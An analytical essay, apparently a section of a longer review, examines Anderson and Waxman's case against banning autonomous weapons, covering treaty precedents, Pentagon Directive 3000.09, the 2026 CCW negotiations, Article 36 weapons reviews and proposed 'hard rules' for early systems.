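The landmine treaty is the closest parallel to the problem of a weapon whose human operator can be removed. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans mines that explode because a person approaches or touches them. It forbids setting off a Claymore mine with a tripwire but permits a soldier to set off the same mine with a hand-held trigger, even though a soldier can switch it from one to the other in minutes. The drafters accepted the risk that soldiers would make this change, and more than 160 states joined the treaty.

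Anderson and Waxman called the Ottawa Convention "very much the exception rather than the rule". They had a better precedent in submarines and military aircraft, where prohibitions eroded because the weapons were too useful, and only rules on their use survived. Recent events support this view. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave the convention because of the threat from Russia, not because the definition of a mine was unclear.

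Verification remains the hardest part of a ban on autonomous weapons. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep tamper-proof records of each attack, so that inspectors could check afterwards that a human had authorised it. These records would help inspectors investigate a disputed strike if the weapon's owner had kept them, but they could not show what the weapon would do after a software update. A legal line can therefore be useful even where the boundary is blurred, but reprogramming and secrecy still limit how far rivals can trust it.

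### The Pentagon's definition and the "hypothetical" weapons

Anderson and Waxman adopted the definition of autonomous weapons that the Defense Department has used since 2012, which seems to conflict with their claim that no definition will work. In 2013 they replied that full autonomy is easy to define in the abstract but that particular cases are difficult, mostly because it is hard to judge whether the operator's role is robust enough.

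That reply only partly succeeds. The Department's definition also covers supervised weapons, so many of these cases have a clear answer, and officials have a workable way to decide which projects need senior approval. But the Department can read its own software and settle its own doubtful cases. A mistake leads to an unnecessary review, whereas a mistake under a ban could deprive a state of the weapon. The Department can also change the rules alone. Tan (2026) reports in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reportedly weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons") that President Trump ordered an update of the Directive in June 2026 and that no new version had appeared by late September. The Department's practice shows that autonomy can be defined, but not that rival states could apply a definition to one another.

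Anderson's use of "autonomous" shifts. In 2016 he called autonomous weapons "merely hypothetical", but a few pages later he wrote that some defences already in use, such as Iron Dome, were in practice "fully autonomous" even though a person supervised them. The two statements are consistent if the hypothetical weapons are new ones that use AI to choose targets with no human able to intervene, and the existing ones are defensive systems so fast that their operator can do little.

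The reconciliation creates problems for Anderson's argument. He said that the hypothetical weapons did not yet exist under the Defense Department's definition, but that definition includes supervised systems. He also switched between descriptions as it suited him, treating the weapons as too remote to need a treaty but familiar enough to prove that existing weapons reviews could handle them. And when he said that autonomous weapons did not exist yet, he drew the kind of line that, according to his incremental thesis, nobody can draw except in hindsight.

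### The treaty talks of 2026

On September 5, 2026, the CCW's expert group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had accepted it, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The group's draft of May 2025 had already defined these weapons in terms close to the Defense Department's, as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. Anderson and Waxman had expected that states would be unable to agree on a *prohibited* weapon. The September text does not refute them outright, because it prohibits nothing by itself, and states agree more easily on a definition that has few consequences. Still, 13 years of gradual change did not prevent states from agreeing on a definition.

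The dispute was over the rules. Tan, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, writes that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text behind closed doors on the last day of the September talks. They removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that humans review AI-identified targets before a strike. The two countries each sent about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

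The wider UN membership was far more favourable. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The United States joined the opponents in 2025, when 164 states voted in favour. The autumn 2026 resolution had the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions are not binding, but the votes show how many governments want the talks to produce a result.

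The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged it to move toward a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on new rules. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, by the count of the campaigners at Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block the rest, and Le Poidevin had reported on the opening day that the United States and Russia looked set to resist (2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*).

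The most detailed account of what followed comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. His publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, which may affect how he assigns blame. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and a new sentence suggested that the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included negotiating prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and they were removed by half past three. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

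ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed to two more years of discussion, until 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen less favorably.

Lack of political will has been the main obstacle to a ban. The reported disputes in September and November were about whether to negotiate, whether the result would be binding and what duties it would contain, and they hardly touched on the boundary between automation and autonomy. Anderson and Waxman's simpler argument, that a treaty would do little to constrain the states most likely to build these weapons, predicted the behaviour of Russia and the United States better than the incremental thesis did.

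The two obstacles are partly linked, because a government that cannot check what its rivals' software does has one more reason to refuse a ban. Neither Russia nor the United States has a veto outside the CCW, so willing states could now negotiate a treaty there, as others did with landmines. These states would then have to decide which weapons to prohibit, which would be the first direct test of the claim that gradual change makes this impossible.

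## The regulation Anderson and Waxman proposed instead

Anderson and Waxman opposed both banning autonomous weapons and waiting to see how the technology develops. In 2012 they called waiting "short-sighted and mistaken", because engineers were already making design decisions that later weapons would inherit. They wanted regulation to develop at the same pace as the weapons, starting with the lawyers who review them.

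### Reviewing a weapon before it is finished

If weapons gain autonomy one function at a time, lawyers who wait for an autonomous weapon to review may see only a familiar gun with one more automatic feature. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman therefore wanted lawyers and engineers to discuss each change to each subsystem while the design could still be altered.

Anderson and Waxman had another reason for early review, which has little to do with gradual change. By the time a weapon is ready, its hardware and software are fixed and the government has spent money it will not want to write off. Lawyers who first see the weapon at that stage will tend to look for ways to justify it.

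Daniel Reisner, who joined them for the 2014 article, had headed the Israeli military's international law department. The three wanted lawyers to work from the beginning with private weapons designers and with the operators who know how soldiers will use the weapon. Legal rules would have to become requirements that an engineer can test. The rule "distinguish civilians from combatants", which can't be tested as it stands, might become a maximum error rate for a particular sensor in particular conditions.

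Anderson and Waxman expected norms to form gradually too, and eventually to "harden". If the United States kept quiet in the meantime, they argued, campaigners for a ban or governments that wanted hardly any limits would shape those norms, so it should publish its standards early. The campaigners make a similar case for acting before armed forces come to depend on the weapons, but the two sides disagree about whether the early step should be a prohibition.

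### The programme of 2012 and 2013

Marchant, Allenby and colleagues had already reviewed most of the options in *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011): national policies, changes to the law of war, treaties, and "soft law" such as codes of conduct. Anderson and Waxman cited this survey and chose national policy and soft law.

Under their plan, the US government would work out principles for its own weapons, apply them, and then take them to its NATO and Asian allies and to other states. Waxman summarised the 2013 version in Lawfare's *A Policy Paper on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He wrote that the United States should insist that every state conduct Article 36 reviews, with "special scrutiny" for weapons that select and engage targets autonomously, and should invite comment on its own procedures. Officials would still have to draw a line between weapons that deserve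 special scrutiny and those that don't, but mistakes would have less serious consequences than under a ban.

In April 2012 Anderson and Waxman suggested that the Secretary of Defense might issue directives, followed by regular statements of the legal reasoning behind decisions on particular weapons. They modeled this on earlier US policies on landmines and cluster munitions, though they conceded in a footnote that the United States had been responding to other people's campaigns in those cases. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 seven months after they made the suggestion, but the timing alone does not show that they influenced it.

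Anderson and Waxman saw secrecy as a serious obstacle. Defence officials prefer to disclose nothing, because rivals might learn what a weapon can do or copy it. They proposed that the United States publish its review procedures, including the standards and metrics, and share test results only with allies. Outsiders could then check whether the reviewers had asked sensible questions, but not whether the weapon had passed.

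The 2013 essay added the *Tallinn Manual* as a model for the international part of the proposal. Legal experts commissioned by a NATO cyber defence centre had just produced the manual, which sets out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. It is not legally binding, but Anderson and Waxman thought a similar process for autonomous weapons could build agreement or at least bring disagreements into the open. They also wanted advocacy groups to press governments to disclose their standards.

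Export controls were the most speculative part of the plan. US standards might become conditions for sharing technology with allies, and later the basis of a common regime for international sales. Anderson and Waxman expected someone to sell cheap weapons designed without regard for civilians, and they hoped shared norms would make such sales politically harder. The regime would be much less effective if the likely sellers did not join.

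They also considered the opposite objection, that a country facing so much uncertainty should not limit its own options. They replied that research decisions could not wait, and that a government that delayed shaping the norms might lose the chance.

### Hard rules before proportionality

Anderson and Waxman regarded building a machine that weighs proportionality as a long-term research project. Its designers would have to assign values to targets, objects and categories of people, and set the confidence level the machine must reach before it fires. US forces already used software to estimate the civilian harm from a particular munition, but Anderson and colleagues noted that people still compared that harm with the military advantage.

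Such a program would also leave a record. In 2012 Anderson and Waxman foresaw courts demanding the code to see how a machine had estimated civilian harm. Courts had rarely second-guessed a commander's good-faith judgment of proportionality, and they thought software might make such challenges routine.

Anderson and Waxman expected responsible states to use "hard rules" in early systems instead of programs that judge proportionality. A weapon might have to hold its fire, or ask an operator for approval, whenever it identified a human within a set radius of the target, such as 100 metres. The weapon would have to recognise a human body, but it would not have to know whether the person is a civilian, how valuable the target is or how many deaths would be excessive. Engineers can test it by placing dummies at measured distances and counting how many it fails to detect. To test a proportionality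 program, they would first need to know the right answers, and military lawyers often disagree about those.

This rule would prevent a weapon from making many attacks that the law allows. Read literally, it also protects enemy soldiers, so the weapon could destroy unattended equipment but would be nearly useless against infantry. The weapon would still fire on a target with people nearby if its sensors could not detect them, for instance because they were behind a wall.

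In 2017 Anderson and Waxman gave a different example, a weapon set not to fire if it detects any civilians. This weapon would be more useful because it could still fire when enemy soldiers were present. But it would have to tell soldiers and civilians apart, which no weapon could yet do. The 2013 rule was therefore much closer to something engineers could build.

### The three tiers of 2014

With Reisner, Anderson and Waxman arranged the programme in three tiers:

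- *An international instrument.* At a minimum it would confirm that existing law governs autonomous weapons, that they are not inherently illegal and that states must review them. It could also set out what a commander must know and ask before using one. Rules for developers might require a human override, a mechanism by which the weapon neutralises itself, or a minimum standard for sensors.
- *National policy.* Each state, especially one developing such weapons, would adopt its own rules for commanders and developers. Many details would stay secret, but states would publish their general policies and share good practice.
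- *Developers and armed forces.* Companies would need clear guidance on what they should and should not build. Armed forces would write operating procedures and rules of engagement, and work with companies on ways to test the weapons.

Anderson and Waxman wanted all three tiers to develop at the same time. Engineers and officers would mostly carry out rules made above them, but they should also help write those rules, because often only they understand the practical problems.

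Parts of Anderson and Waxman's proposal are close to the binding limits that the Red Cross later recommended. A compulsory override fits awkwardly with their principle of neutrality between human and machine. They raised the override as a policy question and did not say how they would reconcile it with that principle.

### The changing view of treaties

In both 2012 and 2013, Anderson and Waxman called ambitions for a multilateral treaty "misguided", even if the treaty would only regulate the weapons. But in the 2013 essay they already left open the possibility of a later treaty. They warned against "too quick a rush to a binding protocol" and recommended letting less formal processes go first.

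The 2014 article went further and said that some form of international instrument was "probably needed eventually", perhaps a new treaty, a CCW protocol, or a manual like the Tallinn Manual but with more direct participation by states. In 2017 Anderson and Waxman wrote that good regulation might well eventually require a treaty regime, most likely a CCW protocol. States would first need a long period of developing weapons, comparing legal views and settling on common practices, and the treaty would then largely record those practices.

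Anderson and Waxman did not explain the change. By 2014 Reisner had joined them and the CCW talks had begun, but neither fact shows why they changed their position. They still opposed a ban and still thought practice should come before law. They argued that starting formal negotiations too early locks governments into rigid positions.

The stalemate in Geneva is consistent with that warning but does not confirm it, because Russia and the United States might have resisted binding rules just as firmly after another decade of informal talks. Anderson and Waxman also gave no test for when the preparatory period is over, so a government that wants no treaty can always say that practice has not converged yet.

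### What Article 36 reviews can catch

The programme depends heavily on reviews that few states are known to conduct. Cochrane (2020), in *Conducting Article 36 Legal Reviews for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, listed eight: Australia, Belgium, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list, based on a 2006 source, omitted Israel. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that Israel has long had a formal review process, though, like the United States, it has not joined the Protocol. States need not announce their reviews, so the true number is uncertain. But even three times as many states as Cochrane listed would be a small share of the Protocol's 174 parties.

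The reviews that do take place follow no common standard. Cochrane quotes a 2015 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that describes them as "beyond any kind of international oversight". Testing is also expensive. According to Cochrane, about a third of the $9.39 billion US budget for drone technology in 2018 went to testing and evaluation, and few countries could afford anything similar.

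Small upgrades are especially hard to review because Article 36 refers to a "new weapon" but doesn't specify how much an old one must change to count as new. The scout robot's move from approval to veto could be such an upgrade. Anderson and Waxman wanted review to accompany each change, but they didn't specify how large a change must be to require a new review. Reviewers can also go wrong by comparing each version only with the previous one. Ten modest changes may each pass that comparison and together produce a weapon very different from the one lawyers originally approved.

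Systems that learn are even harder to regulate. Anderson and colleagues accepted that people may be unable to predict such a system's decisions, follow its reasoning or even reconstruct afterwards what it did. They answered that operators already use equipment without understanding how it works, and that the important thing is to know what it can and cannot do. This is a good answer for a system that does not change after testing, but if the software keeps changing in use, a commander's knowledge of its limits goes out of date.

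The authors also cited a 2014 Red Cross report, which found it unclear how anyone could test autonomous weapons adequately without standard methods. They hoped that companies and armed forces would develop such methods together.

### Who would write the rules

In 2017 Anderson and Waxman called their process "unapologetically state-centric". The United States and its allies would lead it because they were at or near the forefront of the technology. Governments could change their minds more easily in informal talks than in negotiations, and rules based on actual designs would be more specific than a treaty drafted in advance.

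Anderson and Waxman partly answered the obvious worry that these governments have the most to gain from permissive rules. They argued that leading states have a reason to explain their standards, because those states need others to regard their weapons as legitimate. They looked to advocacy groups to demand openness. They also remarked that governments on the other side had their own interests, since some had supported UN talks partly to slow the American lead.

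That last point is fair, but it is a reason to include more states. Countries that do not build autonomous weapons may still have them used on their territory, and they would have little say in talks among the builders. If the talks stayed among allies, Russia and China would also be missing, and theirs were the weapons that worried Anderson and Waxman most. Anderson and Waxman objected that a ban would hardly restrain the most dangerous states, and that objection therefore applies to their alternative too. The political pressure they expected from shared norms is much like the stigma that Human Rights Watch expects from a treaty.

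### The Directive and the political declaration since 2023

The Defense Department's January 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 kept the definition and the senior review almost unchanged. Under its rules for upgrades, a variant of an approved weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments or targets fundamentally alter how forces use it. If a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. These rules come close to what the incremental thesis implies is needed, though the Department itself judges which changes are fundamental.

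The revision loosened one limit by dropping the senior review for supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment, such as incoming drones. For other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive that review when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the Directive and also told the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In July, Noah Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, but he still thought the definitions were worth updating.

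The Pentagon is building a command for these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, with a mission to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed capabilities. The deadlines she lists concern a commander, career fields and legal powers for buying equipment. None concerns weapons reviews, but reviewers will have more systems to examine and less time for each.

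The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the closest international counterpart to the proposed programme. The United States launched it in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. Governments that endorse it agree to use legal reviews or similar steps, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and test systems throughout their life cycles. They should also check that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

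The declaration resembles what Anderson and Waxman wanted, a set of non-binding standards that a leading military power drafted and took to other governments, though the resemblance does not show that they inspired it. The declaration has no mechanism for checking whether governments do what they endorsed. A government can favour testing as good practice and still refuse to make reliability an international requirement, so the reported American part in weakening the Geneva text in September 2026 does not mean that the United States has abandoned the declaration. But Anderson and Waxman expected common practice to become law eventually, and in Geneva the country that drafted the declaration reportedly resisted that step.
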